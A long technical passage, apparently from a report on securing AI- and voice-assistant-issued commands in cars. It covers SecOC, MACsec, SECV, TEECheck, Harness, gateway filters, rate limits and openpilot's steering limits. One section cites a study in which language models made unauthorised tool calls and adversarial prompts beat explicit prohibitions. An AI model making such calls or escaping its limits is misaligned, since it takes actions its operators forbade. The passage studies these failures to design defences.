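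SecOC's own limit on attempts does not prevent this, because it caps only the number of counter values the receiver tries for one message and resets with the next. To make a short MAC safe, a maker must also limit failed verifications across messages. If a receiver allows N failed tries during the life of a key, the chance that a forgery gets through is at most about N divided by 2^t, where t is the length of the MAC in bits. Keeping that chance below one in a million permits 16 failures with a 24-bit MAC, 268 with a 28-bit MAC and 18 trillion with a 64-bit MAC. At 100 tries a second, 18 trillion failures would take more than 5,800 years.

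AUTOSAR notes that the US standards institute NIST considers 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing, and that choosing the length requires careful judgment by a security expert. All three profiles are well below 64 bits, so they are reasonable only if something else limits the number of guesses.

Deciding what a receiver should do when the limit is reached is harder. If it ignores all headlight commands after 16 failures, an intruder can disable the real switch by sending 16 bad frames. Raising an alarm while still accepting valid messages keeps the switch working, but lets the intruder keep guessing.

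The damage from one lucky guess depends on the command. With Profile 1 or 3, the guess forges only one frame, and the intruder must guess again for the next because the counter has changed. Many units repeat their current state several times a second, so if the forged frame turned the headlights off, the next genuine frame would turn them back on. A command that acts only once, such as unlocking the doors, would not be corrected this way.

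### Losing count

Profile 3 sends so few freshness bits that a receiver can easily fall out of sync with the sender. The full 64-bit freshness value combines three counters. The trip counter increases when the freshness manager starts up, the reset counter increases at a fixed interval, such as every second, and the message counter increases with each message. With the recommended setting, each frame carries only the last two bits of the message counter and of the reset counter. The freshness manager broadcasts the full trip and reset counters in periodic synchronisation messages.

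Rosenstatter and colleagues, from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Trucks, worked out how many messages a receiver can miss. If the frame carries k bits of the message counter and the receiver makes up to R further attempts, it can recognise a new counter value C as long as

last accepted value < C ≤ last accepted value + 2^k × (1 + R)

until the message counter reaches its maximum. With k = 2 and R = 2, the limit is 4 × 3 = 12. The receiver recovers if any of the next 12 messages reaches it, which at 50 messages a second gives it 240 milliseconds. After that it rejects every genuine message until the next synchronisation. In the researchers' example, with an eight-bit message counter, the wait can last 255 messages from the last one it accepted, or 5.1 seconds, about ten times as long as AUTOSAR's headlamp example allows for reaching the safe state.

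A watchdog reset or waking after a long sleep is enough to put an ECU in this position, and Profile 3 gives it no way to request help. The researchers also identified other weaknesses. If one central unit manages freshness for the whole car, its failure affects every protected message, so a car with an ASIL D function that depends on it would need a second manager with different hardware and software. Profile 3 also has no rule for raising the trip counter when the reset counter runs out, so the manager keeps sending the highest value and the protection against old messages ends. With a 24-bit reset counter that rises once a second, this would take 194 days without a restart, which is unlikely in a family car.

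Their remedy is to let a receiver request synchronisation. They tested it with one sending and two receiving microcontrollers on a CAN bus, and forced the counter to jump ahead by 100. The receiver regained synchronisation an average of 25 milliseconds after it detected the problem. The request, its processing and the reply took 18.1 milliseconds of that time. To match the 25-millisecond average with scheduled broadcasts alone, the manager would have to send at least 20 a second.

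The result is convincing for the researchers' set-up, in which the bus carried only 14% of its capacity. They expect a request or reply with a suitable priority to get through within 20 milliseconds even on a busy bus, but they didn't measure that. Starting the car is harder because many ECUs may send requests at once. For this case, the researchers suggest broadcasting every 50 milliseconds for the first two seconds and then once a second.

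Requests also allow a new attack, in which an intruder could resend old ones to push the counter towards its limit. With a 28-bit counter and a cap of two requests a second, this would take 4.2 years of continuous resending. AUTOSAR's 2024 text still lists the same three profiles and does not include the fourth that the researchers proposed.

### Protection against faults and protection of single links

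SecOC detects forged messages, which the end-to-end protection described earlier does not. It also detects accidental damage, but it doesn't replace the end-to-end checksum, because it works in the basic software, below the application. If a bug corrupts a value on its way from the lamp program to the SecOC module, the module computes a valid MAC for the corrupted value. The end-to-end checksum exposes the error because the lamp program computed it before the value was corrupted.

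A safety-related command may therefore need both end-to-end protection and SecOC authentication. With an illustrative eight-bit checksum and four-bit counter, a Profile 1 frame would have only 20 bits left for the command. AUTOSAR allows SecOC to reuse the end-to-end counter as part of its freshness value, but a four-bit counter repeats after 16 messages, so the maker has to combine it with a timestamp that changes before then.

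Cars increasingly use Ethernet between their larger computers, where the usual alternative is MACsec. "MAC" here stands for media access control, not message authentication code. MACsec protects every Ethernet frame on the link between two neighbouring ports. The *Automotive MACsec Specification* (2025) from OPEN Alliance, an industry group for automotive Ethernet, requires two modes, one that only authenticates frames and one that also encrypts them. A port that finds an invalid frame but cannot drop it must forward it with a damaged checksum so that the next device discards it. Ports must also support at least eight rules that let chosen frames pass without protection, and each rule is a gap that the maker needs to justify.

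MACsec can use a full 128-bit code because Ethernet frames are large, but its protection ends at the next port. Suppose the connected platform sends a lamp request over Ethernet to a gateway, which turns it into a CAN frame. MACsec lets the gateway verify that the request came from the device at the other end of the cable, but it doesn't authenticate the CAN frame to the lamp ECU. If the gateway adds a SecOC MAC, the lamp ECU can verify that the gateway sent the command, but it has to rely on the gateway to have checked where the request came from. If the platform instead computes the SecOC MAC and the gateway passes it on unchanged, the lamp ECU can verify the platform's message directly, but the platform must hold the key for headlight commands.

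The CAN counterpart is CANsec, which belongs to CAN XL, the newest generation of the bus. A CAN XL frame can carry up to 2,048 bytes, according to Fraunhofer IPMS, a German research institute, so a 16-byte code would take less than 1% of a full frame. CANsec occupies part of the frame's data field, according to CAN in Automation's *Cybersecurity for CAN*. In December 2025, the specification was still unfinished after several years of work. Wiemer and colleagues, from Bosch, NXP and Offenburg University of Applied Sciences, proposed wrapping CAN XL frames as virtual Ethernet frames so that existing MACsec designs could protect them. They submitted the idea to the group writing the specification.

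They argue that SecOC's dependence on software makes it hard to move fully into hardware and limits how well it scales as data rates rise. That is a good reason to put protection in the link itself. But neither MACsec nor CANsec protects lamps on a classic CAN bus, and even the 2025 automotive MACsec specification does not cover Ethernet lines that several units share.

### Who holds the keys

A MAC is only as trustworthy as the units that can compute it. SecOC normally uses one secret key for the sender and all the receivers of a message, so any receiver can also forge the message. Suppose the connected platform shows the car's speed on its screen and holds the key to verify the speed messages. An intruder who takes over the platform could then send false speeds with valid MACs. If those messages reached a lamp ECU that blocks commands to turn off the headlights while the car is moving,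 the ECU could treat the car as parked. The maker can prevent this by withholding the key and letting the platform display the speed without verifying it, or by having the gateway block speed messages from the platform.

Digital signatures would prevent receivers from forging the sender's messages, because the sender signs with a private key and receivers check with a public key, which can't be used to sign. SecOC supports signatures, but the sender can't truncate them because a receiver needs the whole signature. A common type is 64 bytes long and would fill eight classic CAN frames.

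If ECUs authenticate messages with shared keys, the maker has to decide how many ECUs share each key. A single key for the whole car is easy to manage, but an intruder who extracts it from the weakest ECU can forge every message. A separate key for every pair of ECUs limits the damage, but a car with 100 ECUs would need up to 4,950 keys, and a message for several receivers would need a different MAC for each. Keys for groups of related ECUs or messages are a compromise.

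The SecOC module uses AUTOSAR's Crypto Service Manager for cryptography. The manager can pass the work to a hardware security module, a protected section of the chip that stores keys and computes MACs without revealing the keys to the main processor. An intruder who takes over the main software then can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. They may still be able to get valid MACs from the hardware while they control the unit, unless the hardware also checks which program sent the request.

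Keys must be installed in a car initially and again whenever a workshop replaces a unit. IEEE's *Securing Ethernet in the car* (2017), a set of slides about MACsec, outlines one procedure. A new component first proves its identity with a certificate from its manufacturer. The system then checks whether the part was stolen or salvaged and whether it belongs in this car, which can require a connection to the car maker's database. The component receives a certificate for its new role and agrees on a long-term key with a key server inside the car. The server can then distribute the keys that protect daily traffic.

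The same procedure could supply SecOC keys, but it makes repairs depend on the maker's records and sometimes on an internet connection. A weaker procedure would make repairs easier for independent workshops, but it would also make theft easier. MACsec also adds a delay, because two ports must agree on keys before they can exchange protected frames. AUTOSAR revised its handling of this step in its 2025 release, partly to make it start faster.

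The freshness counter also limits how long a key can be used. AUTOSAR forbids the counter from overflowing while the key stays the same, because old messages would then become valid again. A 32-bit counter on a message sent 100 times a second would run out after 497 days of continuous operation, or about 33 years at one hour a day.

### What a valid MAC establishes

If the MAC on a "headlights off" message to the lamp ECU is valid, a holder of the key sent the message recently and nobody has altered it. If the freshness value is a counter, "recently" means only that the message is newer than the last one the ECU accepted. An intruder who can hold back traffic could still deliver it late, as long as no newer message has arrived in the meantime. A timestamp lets the ECU reject messages older than a set number of seconds, but the units must keep their clocks synchronized.

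A MAC key usually belongs to a whole computer. The lamp ECU can use a MAC to verify that the connected platform sent a command, but the assistant, the settings menu and a downloaded app may all run on that platform, and the MAC does not identify which of them issued the command.

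## Tying a command to the application that sent it

Because a MAC identifies only the connected platform, a gateway that accepts headlight commands from the platform's settings menu also accepts them from its music player.

Older ECUs each ran one or a few fixed functions, so a message's identifier was enough to show which function had sent it, and the gateway could discard any message whose identifier didn't belong to that ECU. *SECV*, a paper by Kayondo, You and colleagues from the February 2026 NDSS security conference, points out that gateways still treat the connected platform as just another ECU, although it runs a full operating system and many applications. The paper cites five sets of published attacks on production cars, dating from 2015 to 2024, in which security researchers took over the connected platform and got commands past the gateway.

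One response is to give each application its own permissions. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Identity and Access Management* (2024), which covers the organisation's platform for powerful computers, gives the example of an internet-connected infotainment app that should never reach the braking service. The developer lists the services an application needs during design, and the company that assembles the system confirms the list at deployment. This produces a matrix of applications and the services each may use. The matrix limits what a compromised app can do, unless the attacker also controls the software that enforces it.

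### How SECV identifies the sender

Inside the platform, an attacker can forge a command in the application, in the operating system's network software, or in the driver that writes the finished message to the bus controller. SECV is meant to protect all three, even if the attacker controls most of the operating system.

It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the main processor that hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system. Arm's version is called TrustZone. Unlike a hardware security module, which is built for keys and cryptography, a TEE can run larger programs and take exclusive control of devices such as the bus controller.

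Suppose a carmaker lets the settings menu send headlight commands but limits the voice assistant to cabin temperature and reading-lamp commands. For each application, the carmaker lists the message identifiers the application may send, encrypts the list and bundles it with the program. The carmaker then computes a hash of the bundle, a short value that changes if anyone alters the contents, and signs the hash with a private key that never enters the car.

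When the application starts, the platform recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the program or its list, the application doesn't run. Linux performs this check, so SECV protects the part of Linux that does it by dividing the kernel, the core of the operating system, in two. The inner kernel manages memory, processes and scheduling. The outer kernel contains the network software and device drivers, which have a long record of security flaws, and it can't write to the inner kernel's memory.

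If the signature is valid, the inner kernel gives the running application a process number and passes that number, with the encrypted list, to a module in the TEE. The module decrypts the list and records which identifiers the process may send. If the process copies itself, the copy inherits the list. If the copy loads a different program, the module replaces the list with the new program's.

The module also needs a reliable way to identify which process sent a message. SECV gives each process its own area of memory for outgoing messages, called a buffer, and identifies the sender by the buffer's address rather than by an attached label, which a compromised kernel could change. When the assistant sends a command, the inner kernel copies it into the assistant's buffer. The outer kernel can read this buffer but can't write to it, so its network software can pass on the command without being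 able to alter it.

Only the TEE can operate the bus controller, so the ordinary driver must give the buffer's address to the module, which looks up the process and compares the message's identifier with the process's list. In the illustration, the module accepts a reading-lamp command from the assistant and rejects a headlight command. The module also drops any message from an unregistered buffer. Once it has sent a message, it marks the buffer as free, so a compromised kernel cannot replay the message by submitting the same address again.

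The module computes a MAC for each permitted message using a key it shares with the gateway, then transmits the message. The gateway's hardware security module verifies the MAC, and the gateway then applies its usual filters and forwards the command. The lamp ECU needs no changes but must trust the gateway.

The gateway must also verify that the module sharing its key is genuine. Each time the car starts, the platform's boot software computes hashes of the TEE's firmware and the operating system and sends signed results to the gateway's hardware security module, which compares them with stored reference values. If they match, the two sides create a new key for the session. Otherwise, either the platform stops booting or the gateway blocks its traffic. An attacker who tampers with the firmware can therefore disable the platform's vehicle functions, but the researchers accept this risk to prevent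 unauthorised control.

### What the checks cost

Kayondo and colleagues built SECV on an NXP S32G3, an automotive development board. Eight of its processor cores ran Linux as the connected platform, four smaller ones ran the gateway, and the two sides communicated over CAN.

| Measurement | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean transmission overhead | Messages sent without a gap, no MAC | 6.5% |
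| Additional messages lost | Short messages in bursts, no MAC | 1.5% |
| Added round-trip time with HMAC | 32-byte messages 1 ms apart | 181 µs |
| Added round-trip time with AES-GCM | The same | 247 µs |
| Increase in gateway processor load with HMAC | The same | 8.61% |
| Increase in gateway processor load with AES-GCM | The same | 13.99% |
| Time to establish trust at start-up | Average | 5.83 ms |
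| Time to load an application | Compared with 0.026 ms without SECV | 0.593 ms |

HMAC is a common way to compute a MAC, and AES-GCM both encrypts and authenticates the message. The paper's headline figure of 6.5% excludes this cryptography, though SECV depends on it. Kayondo and colleagues report the MAC's overhead only for messages a millisecond apart, so it isn't clear how many messages the system would lose in a burst with MACs enabled.

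Bursts of short messages are the hardest case. Throughput fell by 11.1% for eight-byte messages and by 1.6% for 64-byte ones, because short messages finish sending sooner and leave the module less time for each check. When more than one eight-byte message waited in the queue, the system lost over 20% of them. The researchers reduced the additional loss to 1.5% by sending each short message to the module immediately.

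Such bursts seem to be rare in normal driving. The researchers replayed two sets of traffic recorded from real cars, found no gaps shorter than a millisecond, and lost no messages. An attacker could still create a burst deliberately, so the researchers suggest that the module should limit message rates.

The added delay of 181 microseconds is negligible for a voice assistant. It is under 2% of the 10 milliseconds that the paper gives as a typical tolerance for CAN messages, and the language models in the York tests took seconds to choose a script.

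The MAC's size is more restrictive. The HMAC test used a 32-byte MAC with a 32-byte message, which together fill a 64-byte CAN FD frame. On a classic CAN link between platform and gateway, a maker would have to shorten the MAC drastically, as SecOC does, or split each command across several frames.

### What SECV trusts and what it lets through

SECV's protection depends on the TEE and the inner kernel being free of exploitable flaws. Kayondo and colleagues exclude direct attacks on the TEE, physical attacks on the chip and the extraction of secrets from side effects such as timing. They acknowledge that the TEE can be vulnerable, citing two published vulnerabilities in OP-TEE, the open-source TEE software they used. An attacker who took over the module could sign any command. The researchers suggest isolating the module further, for example on its own processor core, but they did not build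 this. Their security evaluation explains why each kind of attack they consider should fail, but does not report tests of those attacks on the prototype.

Trusted parts with less code are likely to contain fewer flaws. The paper counts about 6,000 lines: roughly 2,000 for dividing the kernel, 2,700 for the TEE module and 1,200 for the secure monitor, the firmware that switches the processor in and out of the TEE. These figures seem to cover only what SECV adds. The monitor is part of Arm's Trusted Firmware, which has more than 30,000 lines according to *Harness* (Gong, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a study of a different protection system. The existing Linux code in the inner kernel and the rest of OP-TEE must be trustworthy too.

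SECV's stated goals include enforcing a maker's policy on message identifiers, destinations and rates, but the check the researchers describe for CAN compares only the identifier with the application's list. They mention rate limits as a possible defence against hijacked applications. SECV also doesn't examine the content of a message. If one CAN message carries the state of both the reading lamp and the headlights, an assistant with permission to send it can switch either. To prevent this, the maker would have to use separate identifiers or check the content elsewhere.

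An accurate list can still permit a harmful command. SECV would have stopped the Z20's mistaken command only if the maker had left headlight commands off the voice system's list.

How well SECV can identify an assistant also depends on how the platform sends its commands. The prototype suits applications that write their own CAN messages, but applications in Android Automotive, Google's operating system for cars, don't do this. Gong and colleagues explain that only one process, called the vehicle hardware abstraction layer, may use the vehicle network, and it acts on requests from the others. If a carmaker added SECV to such a system unchanged, the module would identify this one process as the sender of every command and would again be unable to distinguish the assistant from the settings menu.

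Virtual machines cause a similar problem. Kayondo and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be matching each application, and its virtual network connection, to the commands that reach the vehicle. They suggest doing this with a secure module in the hypervisor.

Automotive Ethernet would also need a different version of SECV, because Linux rewrites Ethernet messages many times before sending them and the inner kernel would have to approve every change. The researchers propose giving applications a route to the TEE that avoids the kernel's network software, but they haven't built it. *Building Automotive Security on Internet Standards* (2025) describes another approach to Ethernet, in which each in-car service has its own credential that other computers in the car can verify without contacting a remote server. The target is to authenticate and authorise a service in under 200 milliseconds,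 which would be slow for every message but is acceptable when one program first connects to another.

### TEECheck and Harness

Two earlier systems also separate the programs on one computer, but they place their trust in different components.

| | SECV | TEECheck | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer it protects | Connected platform running Linux | Microcontroller in an ECU | Infotainment system running Android |
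| How it identifies a sender | Address of a protected buffer | MAC computed with the task's own key | Hypervisor's record of protected processes |
| What must be trustworthy | TEE, inner kernel and gateway | TEE, plus the operating system to tell tasks apart | Hypervisor and all the protected programs |
| What an attacker who controls the untrusted part of the operating system can do | Block commands but not forge them | Pose as any task on the same ECU, within its rate limit | Block protected commands but not forge them |
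| Rate limit | Suggested | Built and tested | None |

*TEECheck* (Mishra, Chantem and Gerdes, 2020) uses TrustZone on a small microcontroller. Each task on the ECU has its own secret key, and a memory protection unit stops the other tasks from reading it. To send a message, a task computes a MAC and passes the message, the MAC and its task number to the TEE. The TEE verifies the MAC with its own copy of the key, then assigns the task's CAN identifier, so a compromised engine-display task, for example, can't label its message as a brake command.

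The TEE then checks how long ago the task last sent a message and drops the new one if it comes too soon. The task's MAC never leaves the ECU, so TEECheck adds no bus traffic and receivers need no changes. But without the MAC, receivers can't recognise a forged message from an unprotected ECU or from a device that someone has wired to the bus.

The weak point inside the ECU is the operating system, which configures the memory protection unit each time it switches tasks. An attacker who controls the operating system can read every task's key. Even then, the TEE has no keys for tasks on other ECUs and will not send their messages, and the rate limit still works because it runs entirely inside the TEE. Kayondo and colleagues criticise TEECheck for assuming a trustworthy operating system, which is fair for the sender check but not for the rate limit.

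Sending a message through TEECheck took 477 microseconds longer than sending it directly, on a processor running at 12 MHz. The rate limit accounted for about 7 of those microseconds. Mishra and colleagues estimate that the total added delay would be about 50 microseconds on a typical ECU, which runs at over 100 MHz. They tested a single microcontroller that received its own messages, which is enough to measure the delay but doesn't show how the system behaves among dozens of other ECUs.

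The industry hasn't settled how widely to use this kind of hardware. *Cybersecurity Vehicle Forum 2026*, from GlobalPlatform, which publishes standards for secure chips, lists as an open question where small TEEs on microcontrollers add value beyond the hardware security modules that cars already have.

Harness, from Zhejiang University, protects more of the path a command takes, starting at the touchscreen. It uses separate protected processes for the car-control apps, Android's car service, the vehicle hardware abstraction layer and the program that assembles the screen image. A module in the hypervisor isolates these processes from the rest of Android and prevents other software from calling the protected car functions. Harness gives each ECU its own key and shares the keys only with the process that sends the commands.

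Harness also checks that someone pressed the button. Its hypervisor module records touches as they arrive from the screen's driver and compares them with the touches that Android reports to the app. If they don't match, the app should not perform the action. An attacker who controls Android therefore can't open a window by faking a tap. SECV and TEECheck don't check whether a person did anything.

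The researchers simulated several kinds of attack on their prototype, which detected them all. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer, calls to car functions took 22% longer on average. The test did not include a real vehicle network, which would add delay to every call and so make the percentage smaller in a car. Kayondo and colleagues report that Harness had much higher communication overhead than SECV, but they attribute this partly to the hardware, so the comparison is weak evidence about the designs.

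Harness is less useful for a voice assistant. A spoken request produces no touch to compare, and Gong and colleagues exclude attacks on AI models, giving voice assistants as an example. If the maker leaves the assistant outside the protected group, it can't operate the protected functions. If the maker includes it, the touch check doesn't apply to its commands, and it can call any protected function, because Harness treats all programs in the group as mutually trusted. Gong and colleagues say the hypervisor could enforce a separate rule for each function, but the prototype doesn't.

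### Whether a language model has its own identity

No published vehicle system appears to give a language model its own sender identity on the bus. SECV could identify the program that contains an assistant, provided that program sends its own messages, but the paper doesn't discuss language models. The identity would belong to the program, not the model. If the model runs in the cloud, the signed bundle in the car contains only the software that relays its tool calls, so the signature stays valid when the AI company replaces the model.

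Little research on in-car assistants ties a command to the application that sent it. Afroze and colleagues deal with the speaker's identity, not the model's. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a simulated in-car agent in which conventional software compares each proposed tool call with the maker's rules. That software can block a forbidden call, but when it allows one, nothing in the resulting message shows that it came from a model. *Securing the AI-Driven Vehicle* describes hardware that validates the identity of devices on a car's network, including the processors that run AI. This identifies the computer, not the software running on it.

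Open-source software for connecting models to cars already exists. Eclipse Kuksa stores a vehicle's signals under standard names, such as speed or the target position of a window. Eclipse SDV describes an assistant called CarMate that receives simulated driving data through Kuksa. Glama's *Kuksa MCP Server* lists a program that also lets a language model set an actuator's target value. The program can send Kuksa an authorisation token, but by default it sends none. A token would identify the connecting program, so Kuksa could not distinguish between two models that used the same copy of it.

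The clearest proposal for separate identities is in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025), a survey that uses autonomous driving as its example. It proposes that every language model, whether in a car, at the roadside or in the cloud, should have its own key pair and signed certificate, and should prove its identity at every interaction. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), another survey, describes the industry as moving towards verifiable identities for AI agents, each linked to a responsible person or legal entity. Neither survey reports such a system working in a vehicle. A certificate would let a maker shut out a model it had withdrawn.

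Researchers have built related systems for other machines and for office software. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes one for robots controlled by language models. An authorised operator signs a description of the robot's mission. Before the robot acts, a small conventional program checks that the action belongs to the mission, and a second one checks that it is safe. The operator and the robot have identities, but the model doesn't need one, because the robot accepts only actions that the signed mission covers.

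*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) shows why such checks belong outside the model. The researchers gave three language models access to tools the models were not supposed to use, and the rate of unauthorised calls ranged from 48.5% to 68.5%. Even when the instructions listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, up to 37% of adversarial attempts succeeded. A separate program that hid the forbidden tools and checked each call against a signed token reduced the rate to zero. That result assumes that nobody has stolen the signing key or tampered with the list of tools.

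*AgentCap* (2026) comes closest to giving an agent a sender identity, though it protects software tools rather than a vehicle bus. A central program issues a signed token that names one agent, one action and one resource, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. Before each call, a gateway checks that the signature is valid, that the token has not expired, been revoked or run out of calls, and that the agent and its request match the token.

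An agent can pass its authority on to another agent, but only within limits. If the original token has budget *b*, expiry time *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the new token must name the same action and resource and satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A token's depth falls with each handover, so a token with a depth of 2 can be handed over at most twice more. Like other digitally signed messages, these tokens are too large for a classic CAN frame, so a car that used them would have to check the token before turning the request into a CAN message.

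## Filtering commands and limiting their rate and size

A genuine, correctly identified application can still send the wrong command, as the Z20's voice system did, so car makers also limit the commands themselves. A gateway can block messages that don't need to cross from one network to another, and the gateway or the receiving ECU can limit how often it accepts a command and how much the commanded value changes.

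### What a gateway checks

Suppose a gateway joins three networks: one for the connected platform, one for body functions such as lamps and doors, and one for steering and brakes. Its routing table lists where each message should go. The table's main purpose is delivery, but it also protects the car. If the table has no entry for sending steering commands from the platform to the steering and brake network, the gateway doesn't forward them.

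If a gateway routes messages by identifier alone, a program on the platform can easily spoof them. For example, if the gateway has a route for headlight messages from the stalk on the steering column, the program can send a message with the same identifier and the gateway will deliver it. An allow list prevents this by pairing each identifier with the network it may come from. The gateway can detect which of its connectors a frame arrived on, and software on the platform can't change that, but this check can't distinguish between two units on the same network.

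The table below gives example rules for messages from the platform. The gateway applies them from left to right and drops any message that isn't listed.

| Message from the platform | May it cross? | Payload check | Rule that depends on vehicle state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin temperature | Yes | 16 to 28 °C | None |
| Reading lamp | Yes | On or off, all other bits zero | None |
| Headlights | Yes | On or off | "Off" only when parked |
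| Steering | No | – | – |

The platform can also filter its own messages. The Android Open Source Project's *Vehicle system isolation* describes using SELinux, a set of access rules that the Linux kernel enforces, to limit the types of CAN message that the vehicle hardware abstraction layer accepts. Fewer bad messages then reach the gateway. But this filter runs on the same computer whose messages it filters, so an attacker who controls the kernel can switch it off.

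To check payloads, the gateway needs the layout of each message, including which bits hold which value and on what scale. If a frame carries values for both the reading lamp and the headlights, the gateway can then reject it unless the headlight bits hold a value that means "no change".

SecOC authenticates messages without encrypting them, so a gateway can read a protected payload. But a gateway without the key can't correct the payload, for example by lowering a requested temperature from 40 °C to 28 °C. It can only forward the message or drop it.

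A rule that depends on vehicle state needs a trustworthy reading of that state, so the gateway in this example should take the car's speed from the driving network, not from the platform. The rule also needs a default for when the reading is missing. If the gateway treats the car as parked when speed messages stop, a broken sensor would let through the commands the rule is meant to block.

The company comma.ai publishes a rule of this kind in its driver-assistance code. On some Hyundai cars, the software operates cruise control by sending the same messages as the steering-wheel buttons. According to *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, it may send "resume" only while it has permission to control the car, may send "cancel" only while cruise control is on, and may never send "set".

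### Capping the number of commands

A filter that judges each message alone will pass the same valid command a thousand times. Engineers can prevent this with a token bucket, a method that computer networks also use to control traffic. The bucket holds up to B tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each accepted command uses one token, and the limiter rejects any command that arrives when there is less than one left. If n₀ tokens remained after the last accepted command, then t seconds later the bucket holds

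n = min(B, n₀ + r × t)

In any period of T seconds, the limiter accepts at most B + r × T commands.

For example, an exterior-lamp command could have B = 3 and r = 0.1, or one new token every ten seconds. If a driver switches the lights on, off and on again, the limiter accepts all three commands immediately. If a fault makes the assistant send ten commands a second for a minute, the limiter accepts at most 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 9 of the 600.

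This limit would not have helped the Z20's driver, because a single command turned off the headlights, and the bucket would have been full when it arrived. The limit could even have made things worse. If the assistant had already used up the tokens, a request to turn the lights back on might have had to wait ten seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres. A maker can avoid this by exempting commands that turn the lights on.

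The maker also has to decide what counts as a command. Many units repeatedly send their current state, so the limiter has to count changes of value rather than frames, or it would block normal traffic. The maker must also choose which senders share a token bucket. A faulty assistant can use up the settings menu's tokens if the two share a bucket, but if every application has its own, ten compromised applications can send ten times as many commands as one.

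TEECheck, the microcontroller system described earlier, uses a simpler limit: a minimum gap between messages, which is equivalent to a token bucket that holds one token. This suits a task that sends messages at regular intervals better than a person who presses a switch twice to correct a mistake.

### Bounding each value and how fast it changes

For a command that carries a number, a receiver can enforce a command envelope, which consists of fixed bounds on the value and on how fast it may change. If u is the new value and u₀ the last one accepted, the receiver accepts u only if

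u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max and |u − u₀| ≤ Δ

The change limit Δ applies to each message, so a sender that transmits f messages a second can change the value by up to f × Δ per second. This limit therefore protects the car only if something also limits the message rate, or if the receiver measures the change against a clock.

The receiver has to set the limits on a command, not the sender. *SteeringCmd*, a Robot Operating System (ROS) message format for research vehicles, has a field for the steering wheel's maximum turning speed. The sender sets this field and can choose "unlimited". Another field can make the vehicle ignore the driver's attempts to override. These options may be convenient on a test track, but a learned component that could write the whole message could also remove its own limits.

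An envelope usually comes with a timeout, because it may be wrong to keep following the last command if the sender crashes. If a steering ECU holds an old command for half a second at 90 km/h, the car travels 12.5 metres while following it. The right response to a timeout depends on the function. Steering can go back to an attentive driver, whereas headlights should stay on.

The driver's input normally takes priority over any automated command. Pressing the brake cancels the automation, and a driver who turns the wheel should be able to overpower the motor. The envelope has to leave the driver enough time to intervene. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that even in the best case a person needs a fraction of a second to perceive a problem and start to respond, and that responding can take tens of seconds when the situation requires thought.

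### How openpilot limits a neural network

The best public example of a learned component behind such limits is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Owners install one of the company's devices behind the windscreen, and openpilot steers within the lane and, on many car models, controls the speed. Its driving model is a neural network that plans a path from camera images. According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma trained it entirely inside a learned simulation. It is not a language model, and nobody can talk to it, but like a language model it can produce an output that no engineer predicted, and openpilot turns its output into CAN messages for the steering motor.

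The limits run on separate hardware called the panda, a small interface with its own microcontroller that connects the device to the car's CAN buses. *Safety*, comma's safety document, sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an older company post, concludes that functional safety doesn't depend on the neural network, so developers can modify the network freely as long as they don't change the panda's code or the driver monitoring.

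The panda sends nothing when it starts up. *opendbc*, the guide to comma's car interface code, explains that the software must first select a safety mode, normally one written for that make of car. Each mode lists the messages openpilot may transmit and the bus it may use for each one.

On a Ford whose own cruise control handles the speed, the list has five messages. They carry the steering command, the cruise-control and lane-keeping buttons, a lane-assistance command and two sets of information for the driver's display. openpilot may send the button message on two buses and the others on one. The panda also checks the messages' contents and blocks every lane-assistance message that contains an action request. openpilot uses only one of the steering message's four numerical fields, so the panda requires the other three to be zero.

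The panda also works as a gateway between the car and its original camera. It forwards traffic in both directions except for the camera's steering and display messages, which would conflict with openpilot's. This block list is less strict than an allow list, but an allow list could drop messages that comma has never identified and that the car's other functions need.

The panda blocks even listed steering commands until the driver turns on cruise control, which sets the panda's "controls_allowed" variable. Cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears the variable. In earlier versions, pressing the accelerator cleared it too. In later versions, steering stays on while the driver presses the accelerator, but the panda blocks openpilot's speed commands during that time.

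### How far a steering command can move in a second

Ford's steering command specifies a curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn in metres. The panda accepts curvatures up to 0.02 per metre, which is a turn with a 50-metre radius. It also limits the increase in curvature from one message to the next. This limit is 0.0002 per metre at 5 m/s and falls steadily to 0.0001 per metre at 25 m/s and above. These limits date from before comma moved its safety code into the opendbc project, and later versions may differ.

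openpilot normally sends 20 of these messages a second. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the curvature can therefore grow by 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 per metre in one second. Sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature, so it reaches 25² × 0.002 = 1.25 m/s². If the car starts out straight and the curvature grows by s each second, then after t seconds the car has moved sideways by

y = v² × s × t³ / 6

which is 0.21 metres after one second. The other rows follow in the same way, on the assumption that the car follows each command exactly.

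| Speed | Curvature after 1 s | Sideways acceleration after 1 s | Sideways movement after 1 s | Time to move 1 m sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.0035 per m | 0.35 m/s² | 6 cm | 2.6 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 0.0020 per m | 1.25 m/s² | 21 cm | 1.7 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.0020 per m | 1.80 m/s² | 30 cm | 1.5 s |

comma's safety document sets a looser general limit of 0.9 seconds at maximum actuation to move one metre, and attributes it to the ISO standards for lane keeping and cruise control. The lane-keeping standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, gives example limits of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for how fast that acceleration builds up. A car that used both limits fully would need 1.1 seconds to move one metre, and a car that reached 3 m/s² instantly would need 0.8. comma's figure lies between the two, but the document doesn't include the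 calculation.

One metre of drift is enough to cross the lane line, because a car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has about 80 centimetres on each side. At the limit of 0.9 seconds, a driver who took a full second to react would be across the line. With the same reaction time, the Ford at 90 km/h would have drifted by 21 centimetres, though the drift speeds up quickly after that.

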